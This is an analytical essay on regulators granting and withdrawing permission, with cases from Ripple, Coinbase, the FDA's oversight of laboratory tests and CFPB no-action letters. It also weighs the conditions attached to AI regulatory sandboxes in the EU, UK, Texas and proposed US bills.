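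The SEC sued the crypto company Ripple in December 2020 for selling its XRP tokens without registering them as securities. Ripple had been selling XRP since 2013. In its defense, the company argued that the SEC had never clearly warned it and that a senior SEC official, William Hinman, had said in a 2018 speech that another token, ether, was not a security.

In July 2023, Judge Analisa Torres rejected Ripple's lack-of-notice defense for about $729 million of sales to institutions. She held that the Supreme Court's 1946 test for an investment contract gave Ripple enough notice, and that the SEC did not have to warn each industry separately. But she ruled that Ripple's sales to anonymous buyers on exchanges were not securities sales. In 2024 she ordered Ripple to pay $125 million. The SEC had asked for nearly $2 billion.

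PHH, the mortgage lender discussed earlier, had a letter describing the arrangement it used, and it won, whereas Ripple had only seven years of official silence and a speech about a different token. Companies can therefore rely more confidently on a written answer to their own question than on a regulator's inaction.

In April 2021, the SEC allowed the registration of Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, for a stock market listing to take effect after officials had read a detailed description of its business. Two years later, the SEC sued Coinbase for running that business as an unregistered exchange. Coinbase argued that the SEC would not have let the public buy its shares if the agency had thought the company was breaking the law.

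The argument is somewhat persuasive as a complaint about fairness, since the SEC's job is to protect the people who bought those shares, but it is legally weak. When officials review a listing, they check whether the company has told investors what they need to know. Under the Securities Act of 1933, an effective registration does not mean the SEC has approved the security, and no one may tell buyers that it does. Coinbase also warned in its listing documents that regulators might decide that some tokens on its platform were securities.

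Judge Katherine Polk Failla let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase continue in March 2024. No court gave a final ruling on Coinbase's defense, because the SEC dropped the case in February 2025. A month earlier, in a separate case, a federal appeals court had ordered the SEC to explain properly why it refused Coinbase's request for new crypto rules. One of the judges, Stephanos Bibas, added that punishing companies under old rules that fit the technology poorly raised serious questions of fair notice.

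Price's *Reliance on Nonenforcement* describes people with a stronger moral claim than Coinbase. Federal policies on marijuana and immigration effectively invited many people with little legal knowledge to take serious legal risks, although the government's assurances came with a disclaimer that they were not binding. A large company can pay lawyers to explain such a disclaimer.

### Promises in Britain and the EU

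A British court can sometimes make an authority keep its promise, whereas a US court usually just sends the decision back to the agency for an explanation. In *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, a home for life at a particular facility, then decided to close it to save money. The Court of Appeal held that she had a "legitimate expectation" and that breaking the promise would be an abuse of power, because no public interest was strong enough to justify it.

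Companies can seldom hold a regulator to an earlier assurance. In *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting Agents* (1989), investors said tax officials had approved their treatment of certain bonds. The court said that to rely on such an approval, a taxpayer must have disclosed all relevant facts, and the official's answer must be clear and without relevant qualifications. A typical American no-action letter would probably fail this test, because staff reserve the right to change their minds.

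EU law similarly protects people who have received precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an official source. A comfort letter usually doesn't meet that standard. In 1985, the European Commission sent one to Schöller, a German ice cream maker that had exclusive supply agreements with shops. Mars later tried to enter the market and complained that these agreements kept its ice cream out. The Commission reopened the case and banned the agreements in 1992. An EU court upheld its right to do so in 1995 because the letter had been provisional and the facts had changed.

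### Half a century of tolerated laboratory tests

US regulators tolerated laboratory-developed tests for decades, then lost in court when they tried to end that policy. These are tests that a laboratory designs and uses itself instead of buying a kit. In the 1970s, specialists typically ran simple tests by hand for patients at one hospital. Many laboratories now offer complex genetic tests nationwide.

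| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1976 | Congress expands the FDA's power over medical devices; the FDA leaves most laboratory-developed tests alone |
| 1988 | Congress sets quality standards for laboratories, which the agency that runs Medicare enforces |
| 1992 | The FDA claims authority over the tests in a draft, then assures laboratories that it will not use it routinely |
| 2014 | The FDA proposes to phase in regulation over nine years |
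| 2016 | A House committee tells the FDA to suspend the plan |
| 2020 | The health department's own lawyers question the FDA's authority |
| May 2024 | The FDA issues a final rule ending its general tolerance over four years |
| March 2025 | A federal court in Texas strikes down the rule |
| September 2025 | The FDA formally rescinds it |

The FDA wanted more oversight because inaccurate tests could lead to missed diagnoses or the wrong treatment. It estimated that its 2024 rule, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests*, would affect about 79,000 tests at 1,181 laboratories and cost the laboratories more than $1 billion a year, or roughly $850,000 each.

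Laboratories had already been using the FDA's tolerance as evidence against the agency. Tribe and Clement (2015), published by the laboratories' trade association, called the FDA's authority a "previously unexercised power". The association made the point more sharply in its lawsuit, ACLA (2024), arguing that if the FDA was right, tens of thousands of professionals had openly broken the law for decades.

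Judge Sean Jordan accepted this argument but relied mainly on the wording of the law. Papagiannopoulos explains in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* that Jordan read "device" to mean a physical object, whereas laboratories provide a service. A radiologist uses a device when reading an X-ray, but the reading is not a device. Jordan did not decide whether the rule was arbitrary and capricious, a question that would normally have included the laboratories' reliance on the old policy.

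The FDA had also tried to protect existing investments by planning to leave tests already on the market largely alone unless laboratories changed them substantially. This addressed the reliance problem well, but it could not help once the judge had decided that the FDA had no authority over the tests.

The FDA's tolerance still contributed to its defeat. Jordan found it implausible that a whole industry had been breaking the law for nearly 50 years, protected only by the FDA's discretion. He also reasoned that the 1988 law would have made little sense if the FDA already had power over the same tests. Congress might have written that law differently if the FDA had been using its power at the time.

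The delay may have hurt the FDA even more than these arguments did. Papagiannopoulos thinks the agency might have won before 2024, when courts still deferred to agencies under *Chevron*. The same rule would have faced an easier test in 2014, under the same statutory wording.

The FDA had taken some action before 2024. In a letter about the ruling, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, calls the judge's statement that the agency had never acted on its claimed authority before then "not true" (CSPI, 2025). FDA Law Blog's *Regulation of Laboratory Developed Tests by FDA* (2019), which opposed FDA regulation without new legislation, counted a handful of enforcement actions in more than 30 years. Occasional enforcement shows that an agency believes it has the power, but it does little to persuade an industry that it must comply.

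As a result, no federal agency checks whether most of these tests correctly identify a disease. Papagiannopoulos suggests that companies could use the same argument for AI in medicine. Doctronic's executives already describe its prescription AI as the practice of medicine. But Jordan was describing trained professionals who use tools, so the argument is weaker for software that makes decisions without a professional.

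### Money, users and reputation

Even an impartial regulator may reasonably tolerate a product it would have refused before launch. The earlier product costs 100 to launch and earns 180, or 20 if the regulator stops it. Suppose it also does 120 of harm to other people. Before launch, the regulator should refuse permission because the product would produce a net loss of 40 (180 − 100 − 120). After launch, the 100 has already been spent, so letting the product continue is worth 60 (180 − 120), compared with 20 for stopping it.

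The company could also rationally spend twice as much on lobbying after launch, because withdrawal would then cost it 160, whereas permission was worth 80 to it beforehand.

Users may also oppose a withdrawal. In September 2019, President Trump announced a plan to remove most flavored e-cigarettes from the market. Vapers and shop owners protested, and some warned that they would vote on the issue. The policy that the FDA published in January 2020 was narrower. It left out menthol and focused on cartridges rather than bottled liquids. Triton and Vapetasia, which sold bottled liquids, later cited that distinction in their case against the agency.

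An agency's reputation can also make it reluctant to withdraw permission. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation at the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the agency's power depends on how doctors, companies, politicians and the public see it. Withdrawing a drug casts doubt on the original approval, and the officials who approved drugs had more influence within the FDA than those who monitored drugs already on the market.

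This problem should be smaller for a no-action letter, because staff have not vouched for the product and so admit less of a mistake by withdrawing the letter. But officials who have publicly celebrated a product have staked their own reputations on it. Concern for reputation can also push officials to withdraw permission when harm becomes visible, as it did for Arizona's governor after the Uber crash.

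### Permissions that ended quietly

Regulators have withdrawn several permissions with little resistance. In 2004, SEC staff wrote two letters to proxy advisers, firms that recommend how investment managers should vote their clients' shares. In the letters, the staff explained how a manager with a conflict of interest could rely on an independent adviser's recommendations. Managers and advisers used the letters for 14 years. In September 2018, the staff withdrew both, effective immediately, in a brief statement, and no major lawsuit followed.

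The withdrawal changed little in practice because the SEC rule on proxy voting stayed in force and managers could keep hiring the same advisers. But when the SEC issued more demanding guidance in 2019, the largest adviser, Institutional Shareholder Services, sued.

In a 2015 letter, the Justice Department told the IEEE, the engineering organization that sets Wi-Fi standards, that it had no present intention of challenging the IEEE's new patent policy, which made it harder for owners of essential patents to block products that used them. In September 2020, under new leadership, the department reversed itself, telling the IEEE that people had misread the letter as an endorsement and that its analysis was out of date. The Biden administration downgraded the 2020 letter in April 2021. The IEEE softened its policy in 2022, so even these mild changes of tone may have had some influence.

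Other permissions ended quickly because later evidence did not support them, as when the FDA revoked its authorization for hydroxychloroquine after 11 weeks. Upstart and Payactiv asked the CFPB to end their permissions so that they could change their products.

Most of the withdrawals that met little resistance let people carry on, while PredictIt would have had to close, which plausibly explains the difference. But these cases make withdrawal look easier than it is, because regulators may avoid withdrawing permission when they expect a fight, and a private decision to leave a letter in place creates no public record.

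### Crypto permission after the 2024 election

In *The Enforcement Mess*, Price (2020) predicted that administrations would keep facing intense pressure to use enforcement discretion as a policy tool. Regulators have used it both against crypto companies and in their favor. After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the SEC dropped its cases against Coinbase and several other exchanges. Its staff announced that they did not regard typical memecoins (tokens based on jokes or trends) or some forms of crypto mining as securities transactions. The letter to DTC and the April 2026 statement on trading software followed.

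The SEC's new leadership could not undo everything. The SEC and Ripple jointly asked Judge Torres to cut Ripple's penalty to $50 million and lift her order against future violations, but she refused. Both sides dropped their appeals in August 2025, leaving the $125 million penalty in place. States could also still act, as Oregon did when it sued Coinbase in April 2025, less than two months after the SEC dropped its own case.

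A future administration could turn against crypto again. The next president takes office in January 2029, while DTC's permission should run until the second half of that year and the relief for trading software until 2031. The federal government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a new SEC could in principle seek them for trades made in 2026. Companies that had followed the staff's terms would have a good fair-notice defense, much better than Ripple's. They would have a weaker case for keeping the permission, since the staff had reserved the right to withdraw it.

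Companies can lose a great deal from such reversals even if nobody punishes them. *Demystifying Reliance Interests in Judicial Review of Regulatory Change* points out that when policy reverses repeatedly, companies may pay to adapt to a rule that disappears before it produces any benefit. A bank that builds systems for tokenized securities could waste its money in the same way.

Congress can offer more stability. In July 2025, it passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a constant value against the dollar. A new SEC chair could not repeal that law. But if stablecoins proved dangerous, Congress would find it hard to correct the law quickly, whereas staff can amend a letter in a day.

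## Which conditions limit the risks of permission, and do AI schemes include them?

Regulators can attach conditions that limit how many people a permitted product can hurt, end the permission on a set date, or keep the company responsible for injuries. AI schemes usually include a time limit and some reporting, but they seldom cap the number of users or restrict how companies advertise the permission.

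The CFPB's January 2025 policy on no-action letters had an unusually full set of conditions, but it is no longer in force. The agency withdrew it and 66 other documents in its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025), a report to Congress, gives the effective date as May 12, 2025. The policy lasted four months, and an application filed on its first day would have been open for public comment for half of that time, so there is almost no evidence on how the conditions would have worked.

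The CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". In the same notice, it said it was reducing its enforcement to what the law required. A company has little reason to accept conditions in return for a promise of no enforcement if the agency is unlikely to enforce the rule anyway.

### Limits on scale

A cap reduces the harm a bad product can do before anyone notices. It also limits the number of users and investors who would fight a withdrawal.

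US law usually caps how many vehicles a manufacturer can exempt from federal safety standards. A manufacturer can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption, for example to sell a vehicle without mirrors or a steering wheel. In most cases, the exemption covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year and lasts up to two years, though the manufacturer can apply to renew it. In February 2020, NHTSA gave the first exemption for a self-driving vehicle to Nuro, which could make up to 5,000 small delivery vehicles over two years. The vehicles carried only goods and drove at up to 25 mph.

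If 2,500 self-driving cars each cover 40,000 miles a year, they drive 100 million miles. Human drivers in San Francisco would have about 39 serious-injury crashes over that distance. A fleet with twice that crash rate would have 39 more, which is enough for officials to see the problem. A bill that passed the House in 2017 but died in the Senate would eventually have raised the cap from 2,500 to 100,000 vehicles. At the same doubled crash rate, a fleet that size would have about 1,560 more serious-injury crashes a year than human drivers.

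The cap applies only to vehicles that do not meet the standards, which mostly cover physical design. Uber and Cruise tested their software in cars with ordinary controls, so they needed no exemption and the cap did not limit how many cars they could run. For an AI product, a cap should apply to whatever creates the risk, such as the number of patients whose prescriptions the AI renews without a physician.

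Nuro never built anywhere near 5,000 of its vehicles, so its exemption is weak evidence about whether the cap prevents harm.

### Expiry

A permission with an expiry date ends if officials do nothing, whereas an open-ended one continues even when the reasons for it have disappeared. Letters under the CFPB's 2025 policy would have lasted two years.

Suppose an agency has given 100 permissions, 20 of which should end, but its staff have time to review only half. If the permissions are open-ended, the staff end 10 of the bad ones and the other 10 continue. If the permissions expire, all 20 bad ones end, but so do the 40 good ones that nobody reviewed. In practice, fewer good ones would lapse because companies would press officials to renew them.

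Regulators can also keep postponing an expiry date, as the SEC staff did with their bond disclosure letters and the FDA did with e-cigarettes. This is harder to do if a company must submit specific test results before officials can renew its permission.

### Automatic lapse when the product changes

A company might get permission for one product and then sell a different one. Under its 2025 policy, the CFPB would have automatically rescinded a letter if the company, without prior approval, materially changed the product so that it no longer fit the letter's description. The agency wanted to prevent what it called "bait-and-switch negotiation tactics".

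Upstart and Payactiv both gave up their permissions instead of waiting for officials to review a change. This suggests that the condition can stop a permission from covering a product nobody has examined. But a company usually doesn't need a no-action letter to stay in business. Once the letter lapses, the company may sell the new version without the letter's reporting duties, so the regulator knows less about the product just after it has changed. When a waiver lapses, by contrast, the company must obey the original rule again.

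AI products also change often. A lender that retrains its model every month would need up to 24 reviews during a two-year letter. If a company builds its product on another company's model, the product may change when the supplier updates that model.

The FDA's system of approving planned changes in advance is more practical. Under a similar system, a regulator could let a lender retrain its model on new loans as long as accuracy stayed above an agreed level for every group of applicants, but require a review before the lender added a new kind of data.

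### Bans on advertising the permission

Customers may take permission as a sign of quality, and companies have a reason to encourage this. The CFPB's 2025 conditions prohibited companies from advertising that they had a letter. The agency considered such marketing "inherently deceptive to consumers".

Older laws have similar bans. One forbids telling investors that registration means SEC approval, and the cover of a prospectus must also state that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the securities. Under an FDA regulation, a company misbrands a medical device if it gives the impression that clearance amounts to official approval.

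Such bans did not stop some antibody test sellers from falsely claiming FDA approval. They also do not apply to journalists, investors or the officials, who may publicize the permission more effectively than the company could.

An American regulator that bans truthful advertising may also lose in court. In 1997, Congress let pharmacies make certain custom-mixed drugs without FDA approval if they did not advertise them. The Supreme Court struck down the advertising ban 5–4 in *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002). It suggested that the government could instead require a label warning that the FDA had not tested the drug and that its risks were unknown.

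That alternative also fits the drug experiments described earlier, in which statements about missing evidence corrected people's beliefs better than statements about legal status. A regulator could ban false claims of approval and require the company to say what nobody has tested yet.

### Letters open to competitors

A letter to one company can give it a head start over rivals with equally good products. The CFPB had this concern about Upstart, so under the 2025 policy it would not approve a letter on any topic for only one firm. Officials would contact the applicant's competitors and invite them to apply too.

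The first applicant would then pay to resolve the legal questions but share the benefit with later applicants. Suppose an application costs $300,000, and a letter is worth $500,000 to a company if no one else has one, but only $200,000 to each company if five have one. The five letters would be worth $1 million in total, but no company wants to apply first because it would spend $300,000 on a letter worth $200,000. The agency could reduce this problem by charging later applicants part of the first company's costs.

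Opening letters to competitors can also conflict with a limit on scale. If a regulator caps one AI lender at 10,000 borrowers and then admits four rivals on the same terms, 50,000 people could borrow through a new and possibly faulty type of model. A single cap shared by all five would avoid this, but the companies might then race to sign up customers.

The SEC staff's April 2026 statement on crypto trading software gave no company a head start, because any provider that met its 12 conditions could use it. Nobody has measured whether treating rivals equally in this way makes a market more competitive.

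### Public comment

Officials who discuss a product only with its maker may miss a problem that outsiders would notice. Under the 2025 policy, the CFPB would have posted each application online and accepted comments for 60 days. NHTSA also asks for public comments before it exempts vehicles from safety standards.

Utah's medical board objected to the prescription pilot only after it launched, and the state later changed some of the terms. A comment period might have led to such changes before any patient used the service, though the board might have opposed the pilot whatever its terms.

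Two months is a short delay for a product that may affect thousands of people, but publishing an application can reveal a company's plans to its rivals. The CFPB would have let companies keep some information confidential. It also planned to turn away most applications submitted by its former lawyers on behalf of companies, and all those from companies that had faced federal consumer finance enforcement in the previous five years. These exclusions address favoritism and bad faith, which public comments may not reveal.

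### Reporting of harm

Early use teaches regulators about a product's dangers only if somebody reports them. The CFPB's 2025 letters would have required a company to report material information that its product was not performing as expected, including any new risks to consumers. A company that the CFPB did not already supervise would also have had to let officials examine it. Examinations are valuable because a company may hide a failure, as Cruise did.

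Voluntary reporting can miss most harms. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of how often drug side effects were reported to official systems and found that a median of 94 percent went unreported. At that rate, 50 injuries would produce 3 reports, and officials could easily conclude that the product was safe.

Companies must also report how much people use the product. Ten injuries among 1,000 users would be alarming, but ten among a million might be fewer than the product prevented. The IIHS, for example, could not calculate Cruise's crash rate without mileage figures.

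### Preserved liability

A company that must pay for injuries has a reason to wait until its safeguards are ready. A regulator can state in the permission that injured people keep their right to sue, as Utah did in its contract with Doctronic.

That right is worth less if the company cannot pay. A start-up with $2 million in assets that causes $30 million of harm can pay for only about 7 percent of it. That is below the earlier example's threshold of about 10 percent, so the start-up might launch before its safeguards are ready even though it is legally responsible for all of the harm.

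Requiring insurance is one way to limit the risks. California makes companies that test self-driving cars show that they can pay $5 million in damages. An insurer may also charge more for a dangerous product, which gives the manufacturer a reason to make it safer.

Galasso and Luo's research on medical implants shows that companies respond to liability, but it doesn't show whether companies with permission are more careful when they stay liable.

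### A tested way to stop

Regulators usually keep the power to withdraw permission, but using it may leave people without a service they depend on. When the CFTC told PredictIt to close, for example, traders still held open contracts. A regulator can avoid this by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a stop and what would happen to users afterward.

Withdrawing permission also works better when the company still controls the product. California's suspension took effect quickly because Cruise controlled every car, whereas the FDA never recalled the antibody tests that companies had already sold. A company can switch off an AI service that runs on its own servers, but a model that people have downloaded is harder to withdraw.

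The EU's rules for testing high-risk AI outside sandboxes address part of this problem. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and it must have a procedure for recalling the system promptly if the test ends.

A written procedure may fail the first time somebody uses it. If Doctronic were renewing 10,000 prescriptions a month without prior review, Utah could have it send one day's requests, about 330, to physicians instead. Officials would learn how long patients would wait if the AI had to stop. Such drills have drawbacks, but they would make officials less afraid to withdraw permission in an emergency.

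### How current AI schemes compare

The EU, British, Texan and US federal schemes differ most in whether they relax rules. In the UK's three programs, companies mainly get help from regulators. In Texas and under the two federal bills, companies can also get exemptions.

| Scheme | Rules relaxed | Limit on time or size | Reporting of problems | Liability for injuries | Way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
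| EU AI Act sandboxes | No fines under the Act for good-faith compliance | Limited period in each plan | Annual public reports, including incidents | Company stays liable | Officials can suspend tests |
| European Commission's September 2026 proposal | None directly; non-binding | Left to each country | Left to each country | Left to each country | Left to each country |
| UK financial regulator's AI programs | No general exemption | Selected groups of firms | Firms share results with the regulator | Unchanged | Regulator's ordinary powers |
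| UK AI Airlock | No general exemption | Selected products | Companies share results with the regulator | Unchanged | Regulator's ordinary powers |
| Texas sandbox | State licenses and other waived rules | 36 months, with extensions | Quarterly reports | Injured people can still sue | State can remove a company |
| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Federal regulations | Two years, renewable up to ten | Within 72 hours of harm | State injury law still applies | Officials could revoke a waiver |
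| CLARITY Act AI labs (bill) | Consumer protection rules | Probably set for each test | Probably set for each test | Depends on the rule waived | Probably set for each test |

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The original deadline was August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved it to August 2, 2027. The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office run its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

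Under Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers AI regulatory sandboxes, a company and the authorities agree on a plan for testing a system for a limited time before its launch. Companies that follow the plan and the officials' guidance in good faith do not face fines under the Act. Those fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules on high-risk AI. But a company that harms other people during the test must still compensate them under ordinary liability law. A company that departs from the plan can lose its protection from fines, much as if the protection had lapsed automatically.

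The article does not ban companies from advertising their participation, and officials give them documents they could use to do so, namely an exit report and, on request, written proof of what the company successfully did. The bodies that later check whether the system complies with the Act must take these documents "positively into account". This is reasonable if the tests were thorough, but a customer could easily mistake the proof for a safety certificate.

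The European Commission's proposal of September 9, 2026, covers all regulatory sandboxes, not just those for AI. It would be a non-binding recommendation from the EU's member governments to themselves. According to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law, it would create a common framework in areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. The AI Act's sandboxes would keep their own rules. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, nevertheless sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

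The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has two AI programs. In the Supercharged Sandbox, firms get computing power and data to experiment with. In AI Live Testing, officials help firms that are ready to use AI with real customers. The first group in live testing, announced in December 2025, included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander.

The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, uses its AI Airlock to work out how to assess AI medical devices. On November 23, 2026, it extended the program to mental health products in partnership with NICE, the body that advises the health service on which treatments to use. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) explains that NICE will test new evaluation methods in a separate lab, without affecting its live evaluations. Taking part should therefore not make NICE more likely to decide in a company's favor, whereas an EU exit report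 is meant to help the company later.

Texas created its sandbox in a 2025 law that took effect in January 2026. A company can test an AI system without certain state licenses, and neither the attorney general nor state agencies may punish it for breaking a rule the state has waived. The state cannot waive the law's own bans, such as those on AI designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully.

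### The two US bills

Neither federal bill has become law. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let companies ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal regulations that hold back their AI products. Critics were still campaigning against the bill a year later.

The CLARITY Act is mainly about crypto, but one section would create "AI Innovation Labs" at financial regulators. Companies could get exemptions from consumer protection laws for AI in their financial services, according to *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) from CDT, a digital rights group. The Senate failed to advance the bill on September 15, 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). On October 22, EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending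 as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reported that a 49–50 procedural vote had left the bill awaiting further action.

### The case for AI sandboxes

Supporters argue that regulators learn from sandboxes, that people get useful products sooner, and that small companies get help they could not afford. ICBA, the community bankers' group, supported the CFPB's earlier letters and sandbox because it thought they fostered innovation. In Europe, the truck maker Volvo Group said shared sandboxes would help corporations and start-ups work together faster, according to Science|Business.

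The EU's terms partly support the claim about learning. National authorities must publish annual reports on results, incidents and lessons. But an exit report on a particular system becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, so a hospital might learn that one of ten tests went badly without finding out which product failed.

A sandbox also has to exist before anyone can learn from it. In August 2025, Spain was the only EU country with a working AI sandbox, and 16 countries had not announced plans for one, according to European Parliament research cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Spain's sandbox had hosted 12 high-risk systems. The European Commission has to set common rules for the sandboxes. It published draft rules in December 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), but Shaping Tomorrow reported in July 2026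 that the Commission had not yet adopted them.

The claim about small companies is also only partly convincing. They get free access to the EU's national sandboxes, and the UK's live testing includes small firms as well as large banks. But a start-up still needs staff to apply, write a test plan and answer officials' questions. The CFPB's earlier sandbox was "seldom used", according to Banking Dive.

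The case for access is stronger where people already use unexamined products. The MHRA cites research in which 37 percent of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Keeping companies out of the Airlock would not protect those people. Admitting companies could help officials learn which safeguards work, as long as users do not take a product's participation as proof that it is safe.

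### The case against the US bills

In August 2026, 78 organizations asked the Senate to remove the AI labs from the CLARITY Act, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026). They wanted companies to keep obeying existing consumer protection, civil rights and financial rules while developing AI for finance, which they did not oppose. The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) calls Cruz's bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation".

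Critics have good reason to call the SANDBOX Act's waivers too broad. A company could ask for relief from almost any federal regulation that affects its AI product, including one written to protect patients or workers. Officials could not waive the statutes behind those regulations, but the detailed safety requirements are often in the regulations themselves. Texas at least lists some bans that its officials cannot waive.

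Critics also worry that the review would be weak. The agency that wrote a regulation would assess the request first, but the White House science office could overrule a refusal on appeal. That office is small and has less experience than the FDA with medical devices, for example. Supporters can reply that an agency may be too attached to its own rules, which is a fair reason to allow appeals, but an independent panel with relevant experts could hear those appeals instead.

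The most serious problem is default approval. An agency would normally have 90 days to respond to a request, after which the White House office could presume that the agency did not object. If an agency received 60 requests at once and could examine only 40 in that time, the other 20, possibly the most complicated ones, could go ahead without being assessed by its experts. A company would then hold an official waiver that looked the same as one based on a careful review.

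The EU also has a form of default approval. If a company applies to test high-risk AI in real conditions outside a sandbox and the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law rules out silent approval. But such a test can usually last no more than six months, with one six-month extension. Participants must normally give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse the system's decisions. A waiver under the SANDBOX Act could last ten years with renewals, so a mistake caused by an agency's silence could affect far more people.
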